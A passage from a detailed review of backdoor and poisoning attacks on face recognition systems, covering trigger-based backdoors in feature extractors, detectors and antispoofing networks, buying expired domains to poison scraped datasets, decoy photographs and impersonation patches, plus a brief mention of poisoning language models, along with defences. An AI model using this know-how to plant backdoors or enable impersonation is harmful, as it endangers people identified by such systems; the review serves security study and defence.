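| Target's pictures, feature matching, right name | 98.2% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Target's pictures, parameter matching, right name | 88.6% | 65.8% | 99.8% |

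The pasted trigger did much worse than the real one, probably because the network memorized a fixed image of an object that never looks quite the same on camera. The high rates for feature matching should be discounted somewhat, because the researchers tested on all of their trigger photographs after using half of them to compute the perturbations. They also tried only one randomly chosen pair of people for each trigger. Unlike Chen and colleagues' glasses, the trigger is designed to work for only one wearer.

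The attacker also has to know the architecture of the victim's network. In a companion experiment with animal pictures, poison computed on one architecture had a success rate of 81.5 percent against the same architecture and at most 0.4 percent against three others. Computing it on all four raised the rate to between 87 and 94 percent on three of them and 37 percent on the fourth. *Wicked Oddities* examines an attacker who supplies only pictures of the target and knows nothing about the model or the other people in the training set. This attacker is closer to somebody who can only post photographs.

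Dao and colleagues tested 15 existing defences, and most failed. Two methods that filter the training data found some of the altered pictures but often removed many clean ones. One method that repairs the finished model was effective.

### Why a search engine needs a different backdoor

All these attacks tie a trigger to a name on the classifier's list. An extractor for face search also has such a list during training, because its last layer has one output for each person in the training set. The developer then removes this layer and uses only the embeddings. The gallery may include nobody from the training set, so a trigger tied to "Alice" in training cannot produce a match to her unless the gallery contains her picture. Specialists call this the open-set case, as opposed to the closed set of a classifier.

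*Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* (Voth, Dane and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attacks designed for classifiers still worked on faces from outside the training set, and found that they did badly. One test used a hat as the trigger and four models trained to distinguish 100 people: FaceNet, ArcFace and two versions of MagFace. The threshold let one in 1,000 pairs of different people match. The models failed to match between 26 and 86 percent of the pictures with a hat to the target. They also missed 41 to 63 percent of pairs that showed the same person without a hat. Few operators would deploy such an inaccurate extractor, so an attacker would rarely be able to use the backdoor.

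Training on so few people may explain part of this failure. Voth and colleagues used between five and 100 people, and with five, all four models failed to match more than 90 percent of genuine pairs in the same test. Huang and colleagues considered about 2,600 people enough to train a good extractor. The results therefore don't show whether the same triggers would work in an extractor trained on millions of pictures.

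Their own solution is a training objective called Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss. One part rewards normal embeddings when the trigger is absent, and another rewards the malicious result when it is present. To use it, the attacker must control how the network is trained, as a dishonest vendor could. Someone who only adds pictures to a scraped collection can't change the training objective.

### An insider who enrols with the trigger

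*SoK: On the Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems* (2026), by Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues at the technology company Thales and the French research institute Inria, shows that poisoned images alone can be enough to plant a backdoor. It is also the broadest test of backdoors in complete systems. It combines two face detectors, two antispoofing networks and five feature extractors into 20 pipelines, and covers 15 attack scenarios in which the attacker compromises only one component.

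In the main attack, called All-to-One, the poisoned extractor learns to give similar embeddings to all faces with the trigger. The attack does not depend on any name from the training set. An insider, such as an employee allowed into the building, then wears the trigger while the company takes their gallery photo. After that, anyone wearing the trigger matches that photo and passes as the insider.

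Suppose, with the two-number embeddings used earlier, that the insider's face is at 30° and the attacker's is at 140°. The trigger moves both to about 250°. The insider enrols at 250°, the attacker arrives at 255°, and their similarity is 0.996. Without the trigger, the attacker's similarity to the stored picture drops to −0.342 and the insider's drops to −0.766, so the insider has to keep wearing the trigger to get in.

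If the gallery is scraped, an attacker could post a photograph online instead of enrolling. A trigger that moves everyone to the same region should also move them away from their clean pictures, so it might be even more useful for dodging a search. Le Roux and colleagues studied only impersonation and did not test this.

### Changed labels and true labels

The extractors in this study were trained on a version of MS-Celeb-1M, the scraped celebrity collection. The researchers started with clean extractors and continued training them on poisoned data. One trigger was a 15-by-15-pixel square of random colours that covered about 2 percent of the face crop and sat in its corner. Another was a wave pattern of light and dark stripes across the whole face.

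In the version with changed labels, they added the trigger to pictures of random people and labeled all the pictures with the same name. With 5 percent of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded 100 percent of the time on all five extractors. Accuracy on faces without the trigger hardly changed, whereas the attacks designed for classifiers had damaged the models in Voth and colleagues' tests.

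In the version with true labels, the trigger appears only on pictures of one person, who keeps the correct name. The paper reports a poisoning rate of 30 percent, which presumably means 30 percent of that person's pictures. It defines the rate as a share of the whole training set, but one person's pictures can't make up 30 percent of a set with thousands of people. The results were much less consistent than with false labels. On the GhostFaceNet extractor, the small square succeeded in at most 7 percent of cases and the wave pattern in 9 to 34 percent, depending on the test set. The network has to learn the trigger when the labels are false, because nothing else in the pictures explains them, but it can learn true labels from the face alone.

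Le Roux and colleagues also lowered the share of poisoned pictures, using the small square, changed labels and an extractor called MobileFaceNet. The attack still succeeded in at least 99.5 percent of cases when one picture in 2,000 was poisoned, but in no more than 4.2 percent at one in 10,000. They trained in batches of 1,024 pictures, so at the lower rate a poisoned picture appeared in only about one batch in ten, and the network apparently forgot the trigger in between. Chen and colleagues' classifier, however, had learned its glasses trigger at about that lower rate. The minimum share of poisoned pictures therefore depends on how the operator trains the network, and a different batch size might change it. In a training set of five million images, one in 2,000 would be 2,500 poisoned pictures.

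### A trigger that would match everybody

An attacker would prefer not to need the insider. Le Roux and colleagues tried to plant a trigger, known as a master face, that matches people who had enrolled normally. In one version, they added the trigger to random pictures and shuffled the names. In another, they assumed the attacker controlled the training and added a penalty for the distance between embeddings with and without the trigger. The success rate never exceeded 15.2 percent, and it was highest on models that had not learned ordinary recognition properly.

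The geometry of embeddings suggests why this is hard. With two-number embeddings and a threshold of 0.5, a picture matches everything within 60° on either side, which is a third of the circle. With 512 numbers, the same angle covers only a tiny fraction of the possible directions, and training spreads different people's embeddings as widely as it can, so one point cannot be close to all of them.

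Although the master faces failed, the versions with shuffled names matched two people in 95.5 to 100 percent of cases when both wore the trigger, as in the All-to-One attack.

### What survives the whole pipeline

In a complete system, the trigger must get through several networks before it reaches the extractor. Le Roux and colleagues measure this with the survival rate:

survival = detection × antispoofing × matching.

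Detection is the face detector's average precision on faces with the trigger, which is higher when the detector finds more of the faces with fewer false alarms. Antispoofing is the share of detected faces that the system accepts as live. Matching is the share of pairs of faces from different people that the extractor declares to be the same person, counting only faces that were detected and accepted as live.

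For the small square with changed labels, the figures in one pipeline were 99.0, 20.5 and 97.8 percent:

0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978 = 0.198.

A backdoor that almost never fails in the extractor succeeds only about one time in five against the full system. This rate assumes that the attacker's insider has already enrolled, because the formula counts detection and antispoofing only once. If the insider also had to pass on the first attempt, the rate would be about 4 percent, although an insider can probably try again.

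The researchers tested on 4,096 pictures of 256 people. Half the pictures were of live faces and half were of spoofs, such as photographs of prints. The table shows selected results for the same pipeline, which consists of a small RetinaFace detector, an antispoofing network called AENet and MobileFaceNet.

| Component with the backdoor | Trigger | Detection | Accepted as live | Matched | Survival |
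|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor, true labels | Small square | 99.0% | 20.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| Extractor, changed labels | Small square | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Extractor, changed labels | Wave pattern | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
| Antispoofing | Small square | 99.3% | 43.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Antispoofing | Glasses | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Antispoofing | Wave pattern | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
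| Detector, shifted landmarks | Blue square | 99.5% | 35.5% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Detector, shifted landmarks | Wave pattern | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |

Antispoofing stops most of the triggers that cover only part of the face. Without a trigger, the antispoofing model AENet accepted about 96 percent of the same live faces. (The paper labels this figure a rejection rate, but a usable system cannot reject 96 percent of live people.) AENet looks for signs that a face is not live, and a hard-edged square pasted onto the skin may look like one. The attacker trained the extractor to react to the square but could not influence AENet's reaction.

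An antispoofing step that rejects photographs makes little sense for a service that searches uploaded photographs. Without that step, the survival rate of the small square rises to 0.990 × 0.978, or about 97 percent. The 19.8 percent rate therefore applies more to doors and border gates than to the search engines that police use.

The wave pattern's high survival rates need a different correction. When only the antispoofing network had a backdoor, the clean extractor still matched 89.6 percent of pairs of different people who both had the pattern over their faces, compared with 2.9 percent for the small square. The wave pattern obscures so much that even a clean extractor mistakes one wearer for another. The backdoor in the extractor therefore accounts for nearly all of the square's 97.8 percent but possibly very little of the wave pattern's 95.3 percent.

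In another test, the researchers added a network that rejects poor-quality pictures. The reported survival rate of the small square rose from 19.8 to 51.3 percent. Removing pictures can't cause such an increase, so the test must have differed from the main one in some other way, and it provides little evidence about the value of quality checks.

### Why the detector is a good target

Besides finding the face, the detector locates the landmarks needed for alignment, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth. Le Roux and colleagues poisoned 10 percent of a detector's training pictures for triggers such as a blue square, and 5 percent for the wave pattern, by rotating the landmarks 30 degrees. The detector still found faces normally, but when the trigger was present it placed the eyes and mouth incorrectly, and the alignment step produced a warped crop.

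This can do more harm than a backdoor in the extractor because it affects every later step. Neither the antispoofing network nor the extractor has learned to handle warped faces, so both make errors even though nobody has tampered with them. With the blue square, an ordinary extractor matched 83.3 percent of pairs of different people, compared with 2.9 percent for the small square used on the antispoofing network. The two squares differ, but the gap suggests that most of the effect comes from the warping.

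The wave pattern had a survival rate of 93.4 percent, the highest in this pipeline, but the pattern itself also disrupts the extractor. A fainter version barely shifted the landmarks and had a survival rate of only 7.8 percent.

A poisoned detector can also report a face where there is only a printed pattern. The system then crops the pattern and computes its embedding. If the insider and the attacker both hold up the same pattern, the two embeddings are similar because they come from pictures of the same thing. Survival rates for this attack ranged from 32.5 to 71.8 percent.

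The antispoofing network was easy to compromise in isolation. When its training pictures included spoofs that carried a trigger and were labeled "live", it accepted at least 99.9 percent of spoofs with that trigger. However, some of these triggers did not survive the steps before the network. One that the researchers had optimized for the network, pixel by pixel, had a survival rate of only 0.2 percent, probably because alignment damaged the pattern.

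### Paper patterns and a sticky note

To test the detector triggers physically, the researchers printed them on white paper. The pattern that the detector wrongly detects as a face worked reliably, with a survival rate above 95 percent when the insider and the attacker used the same sheet. With the trigger that shifts landmarks, the landmarks flickered between normal and wrong positions, and the researchers could not compute a survival rate.

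They also trained an extractor to react to a beige sticky note. They took 20 photographs of a hand holding the note at different angles, then pasted the note into training pictures. The attack always succeeded on edited images. Ten people then posed for a camera with a real note over two days. The survival rate was about 70 percent when both pictures came from the same day, but fell to around 20 percent when they came from different days.

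The lower figure is more realistic, because an attacker would rarely arrive on the day the insider enrols. Le Roux and colleagues attribute the drop to changes such as lighting. The note also failed when a hand covered two of its sides, when somebody crossed it out with a pen, or when the holder squeezed it, making light fall on it unevenly.

### Looking for a backdoor in an extractor

One common way to check a classifier for a backdoor is to search for the trigger. For each name the classifier can assign, a program computes the smallest pattern that makes it give that name to almost any picture. A name that needs an unusually small pattern is suspect. A finished feature extractor has no list of names to search. In a doctoral thesis on backdoors in face recognition, Unnervik (2024) notes that researchers working on detection have given little or no thought to open-set systems.

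Model pairing uses two extractors. A linear formula translates one extractor's embeddings into the other's embedding space, so that the operator can compare the two embeddings of the same face. If they differ strongly, one of the extractors may have reacted to a trigger. Unnervik and others developed this method for a backdoor that lets one particular attacker pass as one particular victim. Le Roux and colleagues expect it to work against All-to-One attacks too, but they did not test it. They object that an operator would have to run several networks at once and know that at least one of them is clean. Unnervik and others, however, report that the method can detect a backdoor even when both extractors have one.

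The operator can also limit the damage when assembling the training set. Le Roux and colleagues recommend including many identities and capping the number of pictures for each. In an attack that changes labels, all the poisoned pictures carry the same name, so the cap also limits how many there can be. In a set of five million pictures with a cap of 100 per person, one poisoned identity accounts for at most 0.002 percent of the pictures, well below the 0.01 percent at which the attack failed in their test. An attacker could try to get around the cap by spreading the poisoned pictures over many names.

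Their own defence, Early Identity Pruning, works during training. The researchers noticed that a network learns a poisoned identity faster than ordinary ones, presumably because a coloured square is simpler than a face. After the first 500 batches, the program removes the identity the network recognizes best, and repeats this every 500 batches until it has removed ten identities.

For all five extractors, the removed identities included the poisoned one. The network then lost the backdoor, and the attack's success rate was zero after 3,000 batches. At least nine unpoisoned identities were also removed, but the finished extractors performed about as well as ones trained normally.

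Early Identity Pruning has not been tested against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker might keep some poisoned images in the training set by spreading them across more than ten names, or avoid detection with a trigger that the network learns more slowly. Le Roux and colleagues observed the early learning in networks trained from scratch, but they had planted most of their backdoors by further training a clean extractor. The defence also requires access to the training process, which a police force with a licensed extractor does not have.

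## Getting bad images into a scraped training set: expired web domains and wrong labels

In the backdoor experiments, the researchers put the poisoned pictures into the training set themselves. An employee who collects training data could do the same, but an outsider has to get somebody else to download the pictures. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) notes that a large literature on poisoning assumes that attackers can do this, and examines whether an outsider could.

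### Buying a lapsed domain

The makers of many image datasets publish a list of web addresses instead of the images themselves, to avoid storage costs and problems with privacy and copyright. Each address has a label, such as a person's name. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset downloads the pictures from the original websites, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anybody can register them. The new owner decides which picture the next downloader receives. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maker of the list and the later downloader see different pictures at the same address. The attacker can't add addresses or change the labels.

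Suppose a list from 2014 includes 40 image addresses on a fan site, all labelled with one actor's name, and the fan lets the domain lapse. Someone who buys the domain could use those addresses to host pictures of other people wearing a particular pair of glasses. A network trained on a fresh download might then learn to connect the glasses with the actor. Anyone who downloaded the pictures before the sale would be unaffected.

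Carlini and colleagues studied ten datasets, three of them face collections. They looked up every domain from two data centres in May and August 2022, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They calculated what share of the images an attacker could control with 1,000 dollars by buying the domains with the most images per dollar first. The image counts in the table are these shares multiplied by the rounded dataset sizes.

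| Face dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 | Number of images | Downloads a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | 190 | at least 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | 610 | at least 7 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | 4,400 | at least 3 |

Sixty dollars a year was enough to control at least 0.01 percent of the images in each of the ten datasets. Older lists contain more dead domains, but new ones have them too. COYO-700M, a collection of pictures with captions, took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1 percent of it.

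To count downloads, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged requests to them for a year, starting in August 2022. They counted an IP address as a downloader only if it requested at least 90 percent of the pictures that a dataset listed on those domains, and if at least half of its requests to those domains were for that dataset. This excludes ordinary web crawlers. The download figures are about three years old, and interest in these face collections may have changed since.

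The researchers showed that an outsider can take over listed addresses and that people still download from those addresses. They answered every request for a picture with an error message, so they poisoned nobody's data. To test the effect on a model, they replaced 1,000 of the roughly 400 million pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, another captioned collection. The model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen picture in 60 percent of trials. That model learns to match pictures with text, so the result doesn't show that so few pictures would plant a backdoor in a face extractor.

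The three face lists are also small and old by current standards. Researchers often use FaceScrub to test recognition systems, as in the experiments on Fawkes and LowKey, so poisoning it might distort a benchmark more readily than a police product. Larger collections often circulate as image files, and buying a domain cannot change the pictures in a copy that somebody already has. *Different Defects, Different Effects* (Dias, Pinto and colleagues, 2026), for example, used MS1MV3, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M with 5,179,510 face crops of 93,431 labelled identities.

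### Checking pictures by their hashes

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one pixel gives a different code. The maker of a list can compute the hash H(x) of each picture x and publish it beside the address. A downloader who receives a picture x′ keeps it only if

H(x′) = H(x).

Publishing hashes of the images stops split-view poisoning if the dataset's maker computed them before an attacker took over the domain and if downloaders check them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but few people used them. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found that only one per dataset could verify the hashes. The PubFig script did so only if the user ran a separate program.

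The check also rejects harmless changes, such as a website shrinking a picture or saving it in another format. Carlini and colleagues measured this on CC3M, a collection of captioned pictures whose original files they had kept since 2018. Of its 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. A strict check would discard about 62 percent of the pictures still online.

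It is unclear how much such a loss would harm a face extractor. Dias and colleagues removed 15 percent of MS1MV3 at random, taking as many pictures from each name as it had near-duplicates, and average accuracy fell only from 97.20 to 97.18 percent. They did not test a loss as large as the one in CC3M. A perceptual hash, which stays similar when a picture changes slightly, would keep more pictures, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture that passes this looser check.

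After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets, all captioned collections, began to publish image hashes. According to the latest version of the paper, VGG Face still had none. The team also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the download program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared lack cryptographic hashes.

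### Wrong labels without an attacker

Scraped collections contain many wrong labels even when nobody attacks them. A search for an actor's name also returns co-stars, namesakes and drawings. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *The Devil of Face Recognition is in the Noise*, had people sort 3.7 million pictures from MS-Celeb-1M and 2.7 million from MegaFace, a collection built from Flickr albums, by whether their labels were correct, doubtful or wrong. They conclude that in face datasets with more than a million pictures, typically over 30 percent of the pictures have a wrong label. After cleaning, 1.76 million of the MS-Celeb-1M pictures remained, or 48 percent.

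These estimates may contain errors because they rely on human annotators, who labelled the large samples by answering whether each face belonged to a given person. When the team compared three labelling methods, this one was the fastest but produced the most mistakes. Drawing a box around the right face in the original picture was more accurate, but a volunteer could process only 180 to 300 faces an hour that way.

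To measure the effect of the errors, Wang and colleagues trained the same network on the full collections, the samples and the cleaned samples. They then used each trained version to search for celebrities in a gallery with a million pictures of other people. The table gives the share of searches that ranked the right person first, with the best of three training formulas.

| Training pictures | Number | Right person first |
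|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M, full collection | 8.6 million | 74.0% |
| MS-Celeb-1M, sample | 3.7 million | 70.6% |
| MS-Celeb-1M, cleaned sample | 1.76 million | 73.5% |
| MegaFace, full collection | 4.7 million | 67.0% |
| MegaFace, sample | 2.7 million | 63.1% |
| MegaFace, cleaned sample | 1.5 million | 68.9% |

Across all three formulas, cleaning a sample improved accuracy by an average of 4.1 percentage points, although it removed about half the pictures. The paper's claim that the cleaned samples beat the full collections holds in only two of the six comparisons, both with MegaFace. The results better support the conclusion that a fifth of MS-Celeb-1M, once cleaned, is nearly as useful as the whole collection.

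Wang and colleagues also added errors to a cleaner collection of 1.7 million pictures, which 50 annotators had taken a month to prepare. Labelling a picture with the name of someone else in the dataset did more harm than including pictures of people who matched none of its names. Adding more correct pictures does not necessarily make up for such errors. When the researchers added mislabelled pictures to a fixed number of correct ones, accuracy stayed well below that of a network trained on the correct pictures alone.

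An attacker can't simply rely on these errors, because they don't follow a consistent pattern. A thousand accidental mistakes may connect a thousand faces with unrelated names, while a backdoor needs many pictures that teach the network the same rule. A high error rate therefore doesn't show that an extractor has a backdoor, only that datasets can enter wide use with millions of pictures that nobody has checked individually.

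### How automatic cleaning works

In the collection described in *WebFace260M*, each name has a folder of search results. The automatic cleaning procedure, called CAST, works as follows:

1. An extractor trained on MS1MV2, another cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, computes an embedding for every face.
2. A clustering program groups similar faces within each folder. It keeps only the largest group, which must contain more than two faces, and discards the rest.
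3. The program compares the average embeddings of different folders. It merges two folders if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.7, since they probably show the same person. If the similarity is between 0.5 and 0.7, it deletes the smaller folder.
4. The team trains a new extractor on the remaining pictures and uses it to clean the original 260 million faces again.

If a folder labelled "Anna" held 60 pictures of Anna, 25 of a namesake and 15 of strangers, the second step should keep the 60. The clustering treats the most frequent person in a folder as the right one. If the namesake appeared in more pictures than Anna, the program would keep her pictures and discard Anna's. This would do little harm when training an extractor, because the extractor needs a consistent group of faces, not the correct name.

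The first round of clustering within folders reduced the 260.9 million faces to 61.8 million. After three rounds, 46.2 million remained. The team then removed near-duplicates, defined as pictures of the same person with a similarity above 0.95, and people who also appeared in common test sets. The resulting dataset, WebFace42M, has 42.5 million faces.

Its makers estimate from a sample that less than 10 percent of it is noise, about the same as in the much smaller CASIA-WebFace. A rate just under 10 percent would still mean about four million bad pictures. *Efficient, Validation-Free Intrinsic Quality Estimation for Large-Scale Face Recognition Datasets* (2026) also notes that ambiguous pictures and mix-ups between people remain in the dataset after such cleaning.

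An extractor missed 2.98 percent of genuine matches when trained on WebFace42M and 9.88 percent when trained on MS1MV2, at a threshold where one in 100,000 pairs of different people matched. Cleaner labels alone can't explain the difference, because WebFace42M is also about seven times as large.

Dias and colleagues audited MS1MV3 and found that earlier cleaning had left near-identical pictures, people with more than one label, badly cropped faces, pictures with several faces, and drawings and statues. Removing near-duplicates cut the dataset by 15 percent but raised average accuracy from 97.20 to 97.27 percent. They did not count pictures of the wrong person within a folder, so the audit gives no overall rate of wrong labels.

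### Would cleaning remove deliberate poison?

CAST is designed to remove accidental errors, but the way it works suggests it would also stop some attacks. Suppose an attacker fills part of Anna's folder with pictures of many different people, each marked with a small coloured square as the trigger. An extractor without a backdoor would still tell most of these people apart, as it did in the tests by Le Roux and colleagues. The poisoned pictures should therefore fall outside Anna's group, and CAST would discard them.

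The wave pattern that covers the whole face might survive, because it makes even a clean extractor confuse different people. Pictures with the pattern could form a group of their own. If they outnumbered the genuine pictures in Anna's folder, the program would keep them and discard the genuine ones. This would be easiest with obscure names. WebFace260M used up to 200 search results for each of the best-covered names, but only 25 for each name in the bottom 40 percent.

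Genuine pictures of Anna with a small trigger added would probably survive cleaning too, since they still resemble her other pictures. But in Le Roux and colleagues' experiments, poison with true labels was much less reliable than poison with false ones, so cleaning may leave the attacker with a weaker attack.

Repeating the cleaning could make the dataset worse if enough poisoned pictures get through the first round. The next extractor might learn to place all faces with the trigger close together. It would then group the poisoned pictures in a folder as one person, and might keep pictures that the previous extractor had rejected. The same could happen in the first round if the initial extractor already had a backdoor. Nobody appears to have tested this.

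Some training methods correct wrong labels instead of discarding the pictures. *RepFace* (2024) explains that correction replaces the wrong name with the one the model predicts. In a backdoor attack, this might relabel the picture of the stranger with the coloured square with his own name and teach the network to ignore the square. But this works only if he is in the dataset and the model still recognizes him.

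Other programs search specifically for poison. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) describes one method that looks for pictures with unusual internal features, and reports that it works poorly against subtle backdoors. The filters that Dao and colleagues tested were also unreliable.

### How many pictures an attacker needs

Le Roux and colleagues' attack with changed labels used a poisoning rate of 5 percent, which means 0.05 × N poisoned pictures in a training set of N images. For MS1MV3 this gives

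0.05 × 5,179,510 ≈ 259,000.

The attack also worked when one picture in 2,000 was poisoned, in a test of one trigger and one extractor. The table applies both rates to several training sets and compares the results with what Carlini and colleagues showed an outsider could control.

| Training set | Images | Needed at 5% | Needed at one in 2,000 | Controllable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 60,000 | 3,000 | 30 | 190 |
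| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 610 |
| VGG Face | 2.6 million | 130,000 | 1,300 | 4,400 |
| MS1MV3 | 5.18 million | 259,000 | 2,590 | no measurement |
| WebFace42M | 42.5 million | 2.12 million | 21,200 | no measurement |
| Clearview AI, as reported in 2022 | 70 million | 3.5 million | 35,000 | no measurement |

An attacker who buys expired domains falls far short if the attack requires poisoning 5 percent of the training set. In VGG Face, the attacker would need about 29 times as many pictures as 1,000 dollars would buy, and even the roughly 96,000 pictures on all the expired domains would not be enough. If the attack requires only one picture in 2,000, 1,000 dollars would buy more than three times the necessary number.

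The lower rate still makes the attack look easier than it is, because the experiment put all the poisoned pictures under one name. VGG Face has about 1,000 addresses per person, so an attacker who can't change labels could not place 1,300 pictures under one name, even with control of every address for that person. FaceScrub has about 190 pictures per person, so the attacker would need to control about a quarter of one person's addresses to place 50 pictures. An expired fan site might provide them, but Carlini and colleagues do not report how many of the purchasable pictures fall under each name.

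An attacker could instead spread the pictures over many names. Le Roux and colleagues' versions with shuffled names also made people with the trigger match one another, but the one-in-2,000 result doesn't show how few pictures this approach would need.

For datasets built from search results, the attacker would have to get pictures into the results before the datasets' makers collected them. Supplying 21,200 pictures to WebFace42M would mean filling all 25 places for about 850 obscure names, assuming cleaning removed none of the pictures. Carlini and colleagues' measurements don't show how hard that would be. Clearview AI's training set is even harder to assess, because outsiders don't know which pictures it contains.

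The number of poisoned examples may matter more than their percentage. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80 percent, whether the language models were trained on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. If face extractors behaved the same way, a larger training set would offer little protection. But Le Roux and colleagues' attack failed when one picture in 10,000 was poisoned, which suggests that the percentage can matter for an extractor.

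*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) disagrees with Carlini and colleagues and considers such attacks impractical, because outsiders don't know the training data of deployed systems. This is a good objection for Clearview AI, but a weaker one when a vendor trains on a public dataset, since an attacker can poison the public source without knowing who will use it.

Nobody appears to have documented a real case of someone planting a backdoor in a face dataset. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real poisoning of any web-scale dataset. They searched two collections of captioned images, CC3M and LAION-400M, for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. The only suspicious domain in CC3M belonged to a reseller that answered every image request with an advertisement, and they found no sign of an attack in LAION-400M. They did not run this search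 on the face datasets PubFig, FaceScrub or VGG Face.

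## Decoys, morphs and trigger patterns in the gallery

Planting a backdoor in a large training set may take thousands of poisoned pictures, but an attacker who can add pictures to the gallery may need far fewer, sometimes only one, and doesn't have to influence training. The search can return the wrong person even if the extractor is accurate and has no backdoor.

### Crowding out a person's true pictures

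Cloaking one's own photographs does little good if a clean picture is already in the gallery. *FoggySight* (Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno, 2020) assumes that this has happened to millions of people, and that nobody can control what a street camera records. In its scheme, volunteers post photographs of themselves, altered by a program so that their embeddings land near those of the person they want to protect. A search for that person should then return these decoys ahead of the true pictures.

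In the earlier two-number example, the probe of the woman at the till is at 10° and her clean photograph is at 15°, which gives a similarity of 0.996. Four decoys at 8°, 11°, 12° and 13° all score above 0.998. They push her photograph down to fifth without changing its score, so a service that shows only four candidates would leave her out.

For a volunteer's photograph x and a target embedding v, the program solves

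minimize over δ: D(f(x + δ), v), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε.

D is the squared distance between the two embeddings after scaling both to length 1. It equals 2 − 2s, where s is the cosine similarity, so a smaller D means a higher similarity.

How well the decoys work depends heavily on the choice of v. When all volunteers aimed at the same photograph of the protected person, that person still ranked first in 80 to 90 percent of searches, since a new probe may not resemble that one photograph. When each decoy targeted a randomly chosen photograph of the person, the figure fell to about 20 percent. Aiming at the average of the person's embeddings was 10 to 20 points worse by this measure, but it needed fewer decoys to push true pictures out of a list of 50. Evtimov and colleagues used the average when they did not know the operator's model.

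They tested the scheme on 19 people from VGGFace2, with 50 photographs of each, and turned each person's photographs into decoys for each of the other 18. The extractor was a FaceNet model trained on VGGFace2, the model that face paint fooled most easily in tests by Borsukiewicz and colleagues. The scheme might work less well against a stronger extractor.

The paper gives two estimates of how many decoys are needed when volunteers have the operator's model. Its summary gives two to four for each clean photograph, while its discussion gives at least five for the right person to rank first in less than half of searches. Somebody with 50 clean photographs online would therefore need 100 to 200 decoys by the first estimate and at least 250 by the second.

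Without the operator's model, the volunteers have to rely on transfer. The researchers computed decoys on one FaceNet network and tested them on another with the same architecture but different training pictures. With enough decoys, the chance that the right person ranked first fell from about 90 percent to below 40 percent. For Microsoft's Azure Face, they computed the decoys on both networks together, and Azure identified the protected person in fewer than 10 percent of searches. This took 36 decoys for each clean photograph, or 1,800 for a person with 50, and a perturbation limit about eight times the one they recommend for a known model.

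The Azure result is weak evidence about face search on the web. Azure trained on the uploaded gallery and returned one name or none, and Evtimov and colleagues counted an empty answer as a failure to identify. It is harder to keep every true picture out of a ranked list. In searches that returned 100 candidates, at least one true picture always appeared when the decoys targeted random photographs. Evtimov and colleagues therefore promise plausible deniability and warn that the scheme is "absolutely not sufficient for users wishing to prevent discovery".

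Even that promise holds only if the searcher can't tell the candidates apart. The decoys must still look like the volunteers, or nobody would want to post them, so a detective who compares the pictures with the probe can dismiss many at a glance. The paper's measure of privacy doesn't account for this, because it only counts how many different people appear in the results.

Volunteers also take a risk. If one of them supplies most of the decoys for a particular person, a search for her points to that volunteer. Evtimov and colleagues want to spread the decoys over many people, so that a search returns a list of uninvolved people instead of one likely suspect. The method doesn't require the person pictured in a decoy to post it, so somebody could use it to put a third person into another's search results.

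Evtimov and colleagues doubted that operators would adopt hardened extractors, because these tend to be less accurate on ordinary pictures. A year later, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues hardened an extractor that gives reason to question this, although they did not test it on decoys.

### One enrolled picture that matches many people

The All-to-One attack described earlier lets an insider enrol with a trigger, but it needs a poisoned extractor. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* describes the Facial Identity Backdoor Attack (FIBA), which works with an unmodified extractor. An insider wears a printed patch while enrolling, and other people wearing the same patch then match the stored picture.

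The attack exploits extractors' heavy dependence on a small part of the face. The Zhejiang University researchers covered the same region in both pictures of 1,000 pairs showing different people. Covering the eyes and nose made the two embeddings much more similar, while covering the mouth or cheeks had less effect. A patch that replaces the distinctive features with the same pattern should bring the embeddings even closer.

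Let x ⊕ p be the face x with the patch p over part of it, and x_v the insider's face. The program looks for the patch that maximizes

(1/n) Σ_i s(f(x_i ⊕ p), f(x_v ⊕ p)),

where x_1 to x_n are faces from a public collection. Three penalties discourage abrupt colour changes, visible edges and large differences in appearance between the patched faces. The program doesn't need photographs of the people who will later use the patch. For tests on unknown systems, it averages over several extractors and randomly varies the brightness, position and sharpness of the patch.

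In the digital tests, the researchers made patches for five insiders and tried them on 500 other faces, with a match threshold of 0.35. They computed the patches on the MobileFace extractor, then tested them on it and five other extractors. The table gives the success rates across four test datasets.

| Collection used to compute the patch | MobileFace | The five other extractors |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | 100% | 92–100% |
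| AgeDB | 100% | 82–100% |
| CALFW | 100% | 63–96% |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 100% | 52–86% |

Fewer than 2 percent of bare faces matched the wrong person. The paper calls the decline with the other collections slight, but a fall to 52 percent is substantial. An attacker can avoid it by choosing CelebA-HQ, which is public. The threshold also favours the attack, because it lies near the bottom of the range that Komkov and Petiushko considered plausible for ArcFace. An operator using a stricter threshold would accept fewer of these matches.

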